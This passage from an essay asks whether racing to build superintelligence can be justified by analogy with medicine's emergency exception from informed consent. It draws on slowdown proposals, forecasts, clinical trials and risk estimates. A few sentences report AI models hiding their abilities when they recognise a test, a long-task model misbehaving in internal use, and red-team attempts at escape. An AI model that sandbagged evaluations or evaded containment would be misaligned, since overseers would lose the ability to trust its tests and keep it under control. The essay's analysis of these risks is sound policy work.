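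The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support. Karnofsky had doubted earlier in the year that rivals would want even an agreement that bound everyone, so their support is real evidence for a coordinated slowdown. But endorsing an essay takes little effort, and none of them gave up anything under a joint agreement. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies might keep new abilities from the public. President Trump, as already described, refused.

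*Coordinated Pausing* had described how such a slowdown might work some years earlier. Under its scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops the relevant work and the other developers hear about it. They stop similar work too, and everyone resumes only after finding adequate precautions. Nobody has tried this with AI. The best precedent is probably in biology, where scientists halted some genetic experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the next year. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions that success but doubts that commercial rivals can restrain themselves as scientific ones did. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

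Antitrust law is another obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Congress could remove this obstacle, so it is a reason to ask for a new law rather than give up on coordination.

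By late November both companies had more specific proposals. Anthropic had begun waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, and Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's leaders proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The ceiling would rise as companies proved that they could handle each level. They suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as a rough measure of intelligence. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Competitors would have a reason to choose the calculation that put their models below the ceiling.

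Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. That is a good question for anyone who makes the race argument. A developer who would carry on even if all its rivals stopped is relying on the benefits of AI or on its own confidence that it can build the technology safely, rather than on the need to race, and should defend those reasons directly.

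### An international agreement with verification

If the American lead over China is no more than six to 12 months, American companies can't slow down together for years without losing it, unless China slows down too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that they could slow down for longer than this suggests, because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on. That might make the lead last longer, but it wouldn't stop a determined Chinese programme.

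The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on AI that would meet by November. The two leaders were due to discuss AI again at a Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

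These are modest steps. On the eve of the summit, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China.

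But the talks matter to the race argument, because a government that says its rival will never cooperate has to explain why the rival agreed to talk. Both governments have also accepted that an AI accident in one country could endanger the other.

An agreement would be of little use if either side could cheat. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on shorter- and intermediate-range missiles did have inspections, and each side watched the other destroy its missiles, nearly 2,700 in all by 1991. That treaty lasted three decades before it collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

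AI training is harder to inspect than missiles because the same computers can train a dangerous model or do ordinary commercial work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in large data centres occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the training. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check whether the record matched the snapshots. They could also track chip sales so that nobody built a large data centre in secret.

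Shavit acknowledged that the method still had unsolved technical problems, and no government has used it. It would also miss improvements that let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips. InfoCom likewise describes verification as a major unsolved problem and adds that any agreement would have to specify what triggers a slowdown, who certifies that countries comply, and when the limits end.

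### Narrower systems

Developers could also build AI for particular tasks instead of general systems that might escape human control. This alternative has the best record so far. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a program on about 2,300 molecules and used it to find halicin, a compound that cleared drug-resistant infections in mice. Both programs do narrow tasks and could not run a company or take over a computer network.

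Defenders of general AI reply that narrow tools speed up only one step in a long process. AlphaFold, for example, didn't remove the need for years of trials on a promising compound. A collection of such tools may be too slow to cure ageing within the lifetime of people who are now old. Defenders also point out that narrow systems can be dangerous. Urbina and colleagues (2022) altered a drug-discovery program to look for poisonous molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

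Misuse of that kind is serious, but it requires someone who wants to poison someone, and governments have experience in controlling dangerous chemicals. A harder problem is that one country's narrow tools don't stop another country from building a general system. They could help defend against such a system, but perhaps not well enough. Narrow systems are therefore a better alternative for someone who wants cures than for someone who fears a hostile rival.

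### Whether an untried alternative counts as unproven

Apart from narrow tools, these alternatives have very little evidence behind them. No group of AI companies has slowed down together for a year, and no inspector has verified a limit on training. A defender of racing can say that this is the situation the regulation describes, because an untried treatment is unproven. That is probably right on the FDA's broad reading. A coordinated slowdown lacks the decades of use that blood had before the PolyHeme trial.

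A condition that permits researchers to test a treatment doesn't show that the treatment is the better choice. Suppose doctors have two untested drugs for the same illness. One might do nothing, and the other might cure the patient or kill everyone in the hospital. The lack of evidence for the first drug is no reason to give the patient the second. The regulation also requires that the risks of the new treatment be reasonable compared with what doctors know about the old one, so the developer would still need evidence that racing is the safer option. Racing is also unproven, since nobody has seen how a race to build superintelligence ends.

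An emergency trial also gives the new treatment to only some of the patients. If PolyHeme turned out to be harmful, the control group would escape the harm and doctors would learn to stop using it. A race to superintelligence would expose everyone at once, and if it ended in extinction, nobody would be left to use the result. Governments could test a slowdown with much less at stake. They could abandon it after a few months if it was failing because China had refused to join or companies were cheating.

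The defender's best answer is that a failed slowdown may not be reversible either, because a reckless rival might gain a permanent lead before governments gave up on it. This is a real danger if the race is close. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is seldom longer than six to 12 months and may be shorter, so a long trial could use up all of it. A slowdown of two or three months would carry less risk, and governments could extend it only if China joined. If the lead were only a few weeks, the defender would have a much stronger case.

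The reason the alternatives are unproven also matters. Doctors lacked evidence about treatments for cardiac arrest because the patients couldn't consent to trials, whereas evidence about an AI slowdown is lacking mainly because the companies and governments that could try one haven't. It would be unfair to blame a small company for the lack of a treaty, since it can't negotiate one. But a government that refuses to negotiate can't fairly justify racing by the lack of a working agreement, any more than Northfield could have proved blood unsatisfactory by keeping it from patients.

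The defender could still meet the stricter reading of the condition if the leading countries had offered a verified slowdown on fair terms, a rival had rejected it or cheated, and there was good evidence that the rival was close to building a dangerous system. The remaining alternatives would then be more like saline in the ambulance, and developers would have a reason to try something riskier. They would have to reconsider the alternatives if the rival returned to negotiations.

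## Whether there is too little time to ask

Two of the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations concern time. The treatment must be given before a patient's representative could consent, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. To meet similar conditions, a defender of the AI race has to show that nobody can ask the public before a rival finishes and that nobody could have asked earlier.

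### How quickly a treatment stops working

Tranexamic acid slows the breakdown of blood clots. The CRASH-2 trial tested it on injured people who were bleeding heavily, and the WOMAN trial tested it on women who bled heavily after giving birth. Gayet-Ageron, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of treatment delay on the effectiveness and safety of antifibrinolytics*, combined the records of 40,138 patients from both trials. Immediate treatment raised the odds of not bleeding to death by 72 per cent. Every 15 minutes of delay reduced that benefit by about a tenth, and after three hours there was no benefit.

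For a patient with a 4 per cent chance of bleeding to death, immediate treatment would cut the risk to about 2.4 per cent. Treatment an hour later would cut it to about 2.8 per cent, and treatment after three hours would leave it at 4. These figures are approximate, partly because doctors often don't know exactly when an injured person started bleeding. When Gayet-Ageron and colleagues allowed for likely errors in the recorded times, they found that the drug stopped helping at 200 minutes rather than 180.

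The CRASH-2 trial of tranexamic acid accepted bleeding trauma patients up to eight hours after injury. According to *Tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients*, treatment within three hours cut the risk of bleeding to death by 28 per cent, but later treatment raised it by 44 per cent. The researchers hadn't expected late treatment to do harm, and they suspected that patients treated late differed in some way from those treated early. CRASH-3, which tested the drug for head injuries, also began with an eight-hour window. Its organizers shortened that to three hours in September 2016 because of the evidence from outside the trial, according to *Effects of tranexamic acid on death, disability, vascular occlusive events*.

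Prolonged seizures leave much less time. Between 2009 and 2011, American paramedics used the emergency exception to compare injections into a muscle and into a vein, in patients who had been convulsing for more than five minutes. Among those whose seizures stopped before they reached hospital, the median time to treatment was 1.2 minutes for the muscle injection and 4.8 minutes for the vein injection. The drug given into a vein worked faster once injected, but finding a vein in a convulsing patient takes time. On arrival, 73 per cent of the muscle group had stopped convulsing without further drugs, compared with 63 per cent of the vein group. Explaining the trial to a relative would probably have taken longer than the few minutes between the two methods.

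Researchers still try to ask when the window is short. In an American trial of seizure drugs for children, they follow the choice a parent or another adult relative makes within the window or, failing that, as soon as feasible. *Methodology for the Pediatric Dose Optimization for Seizures in Emergency Medical Services* explains that this choice governs what data they collect about the child.

### When asking costs lives

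Some of the researchers behind CRASH-2 think the rules on consent have killed people. In their letter *Effect of consent rituals on mortality in emergency care research*, Roberts, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2011) based their case on an earlier head-injury trial, in which getting consent had delayed treatment by 1.2 hours on average. At the rate of decline that Gayet-Ageron and colleagues later measured, a bleeding patient would lose nearly half the benefit of tranexamic acid in that time. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011), Roberts and colleagues concluded that about one sixth of the patients in CRASH-2 had missed the chance to benefit because of "consent rituals".

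Roberts and his colleagues argued that seeking consent is unethical whenever the delay could weaken or hide a treatment's effect, even if the patient is conscious and his relatives are present. Their position goes far beyond the American exception and is the best medical support for the view that urgency alone can excuse not asking. A defender of AI development could say that a long public debate would be another formality that causes deaths through delay.

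Epstein and Wilson (2011) replied that consent in emergencies is often a ritual, but that companies would exploit any move to abolish it. They wanted the research industry to prove it could be trusted before anyone relaxed the rules further, and one could make the same demand of AI companies. T. L. Zutlevics, who chaired an Australian ethics committee, objected in the same issue of *The Lancet* that the argument relied on hindsight. The delay looked deadly because tranexamic acid turned out to work, which nobody knew when the patients joined the trial.

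Roberts and his colleagues answered that delay can hide a treatment's harm as easily as its benefit. The head-injury trial had found that steroids, which doctors had used for more than 30 years, increased deaths. Researchers have good reason to want prompt treatment, because they learn more from it, but a patient who got the steroids would have been better off with a long delay while doctors asked for consent. Whether asking leads to more deaths depends on whether the treatment works, and the same is true of a powerful AI system that might cure diseases or kill everyone.

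Time saved by skipping consent doesn't always improve results. *Research without prior consent procedure and intervention effect on mortality* (Hariri, Louie and colleagues, 2025) examined 323 trials in critically ill adults. The median time from becoming eligible to entering the trial was three hours where researchers didn't need prior consent and 11 hours where they did. Hariri and colleagues had expected treatments to save more lives in the trials that enrolled patients faster, but they found no significant difference. The two groups of trials studied different illnesses and treatments, and the estimate was imprecise, so this doesn't cast doubt on the findings about tranexamic acid. But it is a reason to ask for evidence that hours matter for the particular treatment.

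### What the AI forecasts predict

The closest thing to a measured window for the AI race is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

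In one of the group's methods, the forecaster estimates how much faster AI makes engineers work. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

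The answer depends heavily on engineers' present speed, which nobody knows well. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo thinks the lowest plausible figure is about 1.04 times normal, and the same calculation then gives about 44 months. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put the figure at about four times normal, which gives 13 months. A defender of racing could choose any of these figures and describe the result as the time left.

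Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Another estimate from their group, the AI Futures Project, has the automated coder arriving in mid-2027 if real progress continues at 75 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 story of how superhuman AI might arrive. The group says all its forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which means that nobody slows down to ask. The forecasts therefore can't by themselves show that slowing down to ask is impossible.

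A much larger panel expects a longer wait, but for a more demanding event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that meets a set standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, gave a median of 2047.

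These forecasters may be too cautious. The panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model from Anthropic had already reached 3.1 hours.

The forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because an AI could replace programmers years before it could outperform lawyers and accountants at an acceptable price. But neither group predicts when a rival's progress would make the public's answer useless, which is the date that matters most for consent. Doctors know roughly when tranexamic acid stops working because researchers compared thousands of patients treated at different times, but nobody has comparable evidence about when it becomes too late to ask the public about AI.

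### How long public decisions take

Governments and voters have made large decisions at very different speeds.

| Decision | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek referendum on creditors' terms | Prime minister announces it, June 2015 | Vote, July 2015 | 8 days |
| American bank rescue | Treasury proposal, September 2008 | President signs the law, October 2008 | 13 days |
| Global Assembly on climate change | First session, October 2021 | Last session, December 2021 | About 11 weeks |
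| Partial nuclear test ban | Final talks open, July 1963 | Treaty takes effect, October 1963 | About 12 weeks |
| Irish abortion reform | Citizens' assembly takes up the subject, November 2016 | Referendum, May 2018 | 18 months |
| European Union's AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Member states' final approval, May 2024 | 37 months |

Even a frightened legislature can make a decision within two weeks, and it can still refuse. The House of Representatives voted down the first version of the bank rescue before Congress passed a revised one. But a rushed vote may lead to a poor decision. Greek voters had about a week to judge a complicated offer that had already lapsed by polling day. They rejected it, and their government accepted similar terms about a week later.

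Ireland's process for its abortion referendum is a better model for a decision about AI. Ninety-nine citizens, chosen to reflect the population, and a judge heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on five weekends over about five months. Most of the remaining time before the vote went on a parliamentary committee, legislation and the campaign. A government in a hurry could shorten those stages.

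International decisions don't always take decades, though the 1963 test ban followed years of failed talks on a wider treaty. The Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world, mostly online, and they were able to discuss a difficult subject within weeks. They had no authority, so their work doesn't show that governments would follow such a group's advice.

A vote on whether to allow a race to superintelligence would decide a much simpler question than legislators faced in drafting the EU's AI Act, which sets detailed rules for a whole industry. The Act is still the best example for someone who thinks democracy is too slow for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through the three-year process, and legislators then had to work out rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal had barely considered. A law that takes that long may be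 out of date when it arrives.

If Kokotajlo's figure of 21 months is right, a country could copy the whole Irish process and have three months left. With only 13 months, it could still hold an assembly and pass a law. On the expert panel's forecast, it would probably have time to ask for consent repeatedly.

### The best reasons to think there isn't time

A defender might reply that the gap between rivals sets the deadline, rather than the arrival of any particular AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, based on an index that combines many tests. If American developers stopped work for an 18-month process like Ireland's, China could overtake them long before the vote. This is a strong objection to stopping all development while the public decides.

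But asking doesn't require that. While a legislature debates, developers could hold back the most dangerous steps and continue with the rest, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did for weeks or months at a time in 2026. That would still shrink the lead, and if the lead were only a few weeks, a vote in the legislature might be the only public decision that could be made in time.

The time left to ask might also shrink suddenly. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each system could help build a better one, and progress that used to take years might take months. In August the AI Futures Project revised its model of this process to predict somewhat slower progress, because developers need time to train a new system before they benefit from an improved method. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland still expect faster progress than the model predicts. If they are right, a far more powerful system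 could appear before voters finish debating the current one.

The possibility that there will be too little time to ask later is frightening, but it is a reason to ask earlier. A surgeon whose patient will be under anaesthetic tomorrow asks him today what he wants, including what to do about complications that may never occur. A government could likewise ask now whether developers may use AI to speed up AI's own improvement, and under what conditions.

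Asking all eight billion people would be hopeless even if superintelligence were a century away. Defenders are surely right that it would take longer than most forecasts allow, but this adds little to the excuse for not asking. Time matters more for decisions that people could make, such as a law, a treaty or a referendum, and several of those could be made in the time that even the shorter forecasts allow.

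### Knowing in advance whom to ask

The CRASH-2 researchers couldn't have identified their patients in advance. To get consent beforehand, they would have had to ask every adult in a city about a trial that almost none of them would enter.

The seizure trial is a less obvious case, because about two thirds of the patients had a history of epilepsy, and researchers could have found many people with epilepsy through their doctors. But millions of Americans have epilepsy, and only 893 people entered the trial, so asking in advance would have meant contacting a huge number of people for each one enrolled. Review boards accepted that this wasn't a reasonable way to identify patients. People who heard about the trial and objected could opt out by wearing a medical tag.

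A pregnant woman may see doctors and midwives for months before she gives birth, so researchers could tell her about a trial of a drug for bleeding after childbirth while she is well and has time to think. Most of the women they spoke to would never need the drug, but pregnant women are easy for researchers to find.

Boards excused the seizure researchers from asking millions of people with epilepsy for consent because hardly any of them would have entered the trial. That reason doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe, which would affect everyone alive. A defender could object that asking billions of people must be even less reasonable than asking millions, but governments already have electoral rolls, parliaments and other means of consulting large populations, which a team of paramedics lacks.

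Identifying people in advance helps only if they can be told what they are being asked about. In 2015, a voter could have learned very little about the AI systems of 2026. But the pregnant woman can say what she would want if she bled, even though she doesn't know whether she will or how badly. Voters could similarly decide whether a developer may go ahead if independent inspectors find that a reckless rival is six months from a dangerous system, and they could revise their answer as they learned more.

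### Deadlines that keep returning

The paramedics in the seizure trial enrolled some people more than once, so the 893 patients accounted for 1,023 enrolments. Nobody can ask a patient about the trial during his first seizure, but once he has recovered, someone can tell him about it and ask what he would want next time. If he says no, his refusal still applies when he has another seizure.

AI developers release new models several times a year, and the public can be consulted between releases. Suppose a company says that its spring model can't wait for a public decision because a rival is close, then says the same of its summer and autumn models. Each claim might be true if one considers only the weeks before that release. But by the spring the company already expects to build the other two models, so it could ask about all three at once, and the three periods together give it most of a year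 to do so.

A company that cites a deadline as a reason not to ask for consent should say what it expects to lose by missing the deadline, and when. If that date passes and a rival hasn't done what the company feared, outsiders have some reason to discount its next warning. They shouldn't ignore the warning, because the danger may be real even if it comes a year later than forecast.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the published views of several forecasters, whose expected dates for AGI mostly moved earlier during 2023 and 2024, later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a developer who cites an earlier date as a reason not to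 ask for consent should treat a later date as a chance to ask, as developers could have done when forecasts moved later in 2025.

The race was foreseeable. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. The 44 months from then to the end of November 2026 were more than twice as long as Ireland took to go from a citizens' assembly to a referendum.

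A past failure to ask for consent doesn't mean there is time to ask now. If a rival were days from releasing something catastrophic, it would be absurd to refuse a working defence because a government should have held a vote in 2023. Medicine handles the equivalent case by separating care from research. If researchers could have asked patients for consent in advance but didn't, a doctor may still give the usual emergency treatment to a patient who collapses, but the researchers may not enrol that patient in their trial without consent.

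Developers who spend years building more powerful systems in case a hostile superintelligence appears have time to ask people for consent. Someone defending the comparison with an emergency can fairly object that there is no usual treatment for a hostile superintelligence, so every response to one would be partly an experiment. That might justify a limited defence without consent once the danger had arrived, but it wouldn't justify the years of building beforehand.

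## Whether the people exposed can expect a direct benefit

The direct-benefit condition in the Code of Federal Regulations has three parts: a threat that calls for treatment, preclinical evidence (mostly from animals) that the treatment may help the patient himself, and reasonable risks. A drug that might damage the heart could be a reasonable risk for a man who is bleeding to death, but not for one with a broken wrist.

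A defender of the AI race can suggest a counterpart for each part of this test. The threat is a careless rival's system, the treatment is a careful developer's system, and the risks are reasonable if they are smaller than the rival's. The evidence is the hardest part to supply, because the developer needs some reason besides its own confidence to think its system would protect people. Even a large body of evidence can mislead, as researchers found in one of the first trials to use the exception.

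### The blood substitute trial of 1997

Several years before the PolyHeme trial, Baxter Healthcare and the US Army developed another blood substitute, diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin. Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Outside the cells it falls apart, so the developers added a chemical link to hold it together.

A good deal of evidence supported the product. Bedőcs and Szebeni (2020), in *The Critical Choice of Animal Models in Nanomedicine Safety Assessment*, cite a count of 114 animal studies. Some found that it improved oxygen supply to the tissues. It also narrowed blood vessels, which seemed useful in patients whose blood pressure was dangerously low. *Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin resuscitation improves cerebral perfusion after head injury and shock* (1996) describes one favourable experiment on 11 pigs. Koenigsberg, Bickell and colleagues also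 compared increasing doses with saline in bleeding patients at 11 hospitals. According to the review *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*, patients in the early trials generally tolerated the product well.

The main American trial began in February 1997, three months after the emergency exception took effect. *Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin (DCLHb) in the treatment of severe traumatic hemorrhagic shock* (Sloan, Koenigsberg and colleagues, 1999) describes the trial, which enrolled 112 badly injured patients at 17 trauma centres. As mentioned earlier, researchers got advance consent for only six patients. Doctors gave each patient half a litre of either DCLHb or saline, chosen at random, and could give the sickest patients up to half a litre more within the hour. Everyone still got the usual fluids, blood and surgery, so nobody went without standard care, as some patients later did in the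 hospital phase of the PolyHeme trial.

Of the 112 patients, 98 received one of the two infusions:

| | Blood substitute (52 patients) | Saline (46 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 48 hours | 20 (38%) | 7 (15%) |
| Died within 28 days | 24 (46%) | 8 (17%) |

If the product had made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one at 28 days only about three times in 1,000. The monitoring board saw the extra deaths and stopped the trial in January 1998. *Diaspirin Cross-Linked Hemoglobin Infusion Did Not Influence Base Deficit* (Sloan, Koenigsberg and colleagues, 2010) reports that a parallel trial with European ambulance services halted at the same time. That trial had enrolled 121 patients, and it never resumed because researchers found no benefit when they analysed the results.

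### Whether the researchers should have known

US Army researchers had raised concerns in 1993 about giving hemoglobin products to patients. They had bled pigs to imitate a battlefield injury and then given them hemoglobin. The pigs' blood vessels tightened and their hearts pumped less blood. In one experiment, two of the 14 pigs died immediately or had heart attacks. Bedőcs and Szebeni conclude that the deaths in the trial were predictable. They explain that free hemoglobin binds nitric oxide, a gas that keeps blood vessels open. A patient's blood pressure may then rise, which looks like recovery, while less blood reaches the organs.

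This may be too harsh on the people who approved the trial. Bedőcs and Szebeni wrote two decades later to defend the use of pigs in safety tests, and the correct warning is easy to pick out from 114 studies once the result is known. The favourable experiment of 1996 also used pigs. The explanation isn't settled either. When Sloan and colleagues re-examined the patients' blood chemistry in both trials, they found no sign that the product had deprived the tissues of oxygen. In their original report, they had left open whether something other than the product contributed to the deaths.

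So a review board could have read the evidence honestly, found a prospect of direct benefit, and approved a treatment that probably killed people.

The trial's design did limit the harm. Of the 52 patients given the product, 24 died. About nine would have died at the death rate of the patients given saline, so the product may have caused about 15 deaths. Without a comparison group, doctors might not have noticed the extra deaths, because many patients with such severe bleeding die anyway. If the difference in death rates was real and doctors had adopted the product without a trial, about 2,900 more of every 10,000 similar patients would have died.

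Companies kept testing other hemoglobin products for a decade, until an analysis of 16 trials of five products found a 30 per cent higher risk of death and nearly three times the risk of a heart attack. According to Bedőcs and Szebeni, the FDA then put all such research on hold until developers could solve these problems. Some are still trying, and Munoz, Lucas and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic side-effects of diaspirin cross-linked human hemoglobin are attenuated*, tested proteins that might remove the free hemoglobin.

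### What AI developers can show before exposure

Before releasing their models, AI companies test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone build a biological weapon. They publish many of the results in reports called system cards. Like animal studies, these tests can reveal a danger before the public faces it.

Companies can also increase exposure gradually, much as doctors did with doses of the blood substitute. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It did smaller runs first to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

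But evaluations have weaknesses that animal studies don't. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter after release, and that users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months. Drugs have a similar problem with rare side effects. A harder problem is that a capable model may recognize a test and hide what it can do, which an animal in a drug study can't. Testing can also be dangerous, because staff have to run the model before they know whether it is safe; the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

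OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some employees use a model designed for long tasks, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. This supports starting with a small group, but it also means that the evidence OpenAI had before anyone used the model was not enough.

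OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, which engineers use for nuclear plants and railways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. Engineers normally maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until the system's retirement.

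Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that the industry hadn't solved alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It still could not fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break out.

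A regulator could build on these improvements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies eventually submit a structured safety argument before a large training run, and perhaps wait for approval, as rocket companies do before a launch.

Even an excellent safety case could show only that a system was unlikely to hurt anyone, and the emergency exception also requires evidence that the treatment may help the person exposed to it. For the race argument, this would be evidence that the developer's system would stop or weaken its rival's. No published evaluation measures this for superintelligence.

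A developer of a defensive tool could show a direct benefit much more easily. It could run the tool on copies of hospital software, count the flaws it finds, and check whether the repairs break anything. Hospitals would then have evidence of a benefit to their own patients before they used the tool on a working system.

### Who gains if the careful developer wins

If a developer wins the race, its shareholders may become rich, its country may become more powerful, and later generations may live in a better world. Under the FDA's approach, none of these counts as a direct benefit to the people exposed. National power might count if it made a particular citizen safer, but someone would have to explain how.

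It is harder to explain to a nurse in Zambia what she gains if an American company wins instead of a Chinese one. She would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, but she doesn't own shares in an AI company and her country isn't in the race.

Defenders say the nurse would escape domination. A government with a superintelligence and no rivals might be able to dictate to every other country, so it matters to everyone that the winner respects other people's freedom. Someone in Taiwan has obvious reasons to care which government wins. The nurse has reasons too, but she may doubt that either power would give her country much of a say. A limit on what the winner can do would help her, but the politicians who talk about winning have not offered one so far.

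The other answer is that medical progress spreads. Smallpox killed people in poor countries until a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it, and everyone born since has benefited. Google DeepMind put AlphaFold's predictions online for anyone to use. But new treatments can take a long time to reach poor countries. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996 at more than $10,000 a year. By the time an Indian manufacturer offered it for about $350 a year in 2001, AIDS had killed millions more Africans. Bostrom's calculation that even a very risky launch can raise average life expectancy assumes that the new medicine reaches people everywhere.

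The medical answer also isn't a reason to prefer a particular winner. If AI finds a cure for malaria, the nurse's patients will need it whether the company that built it is in California or Hangzhou. She therefore has a reason to want AI developed, but not to want anyone to hurry to beat a rival.

Developers could make the benefit less speculative by committing in advance to share it. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors of medical trials should plan for participants' access to treatments that prove beneficial. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. An enforceable promise like this would be some evidence that people outside the race would gain, but it would not help them if the launch killed them.

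### What the estimates of catastrophe measure

Deciding whether the risks are reasonable requires some idea of their size, which researchers have tried to estimate in several ways. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the path to disaster into six steps, assigned his own probability to each, and multiplied them. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters debate one another for months. Others, including Amodei and Häggström, have given personal judgements.

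| Source | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later raised to over 10% |
| Superforecasters in the debate | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the debate | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Amodei | 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | 10–25% |
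| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | 5% (median) |
| Häggström | 2025 | Extinction caused by AI | "Double-digit" percentages |

The estimates describe different events over different periods, so they disagree less than they seem to. But they are also sensitive to assumptions and question wording. Carlsmith gave two of his six steps a probability of 40 per cent, and changing both to 60 would raise his total from 5 per cent to about 12. In Grace's survey, some respondents were asked a narrower question about extinction or loss of power because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

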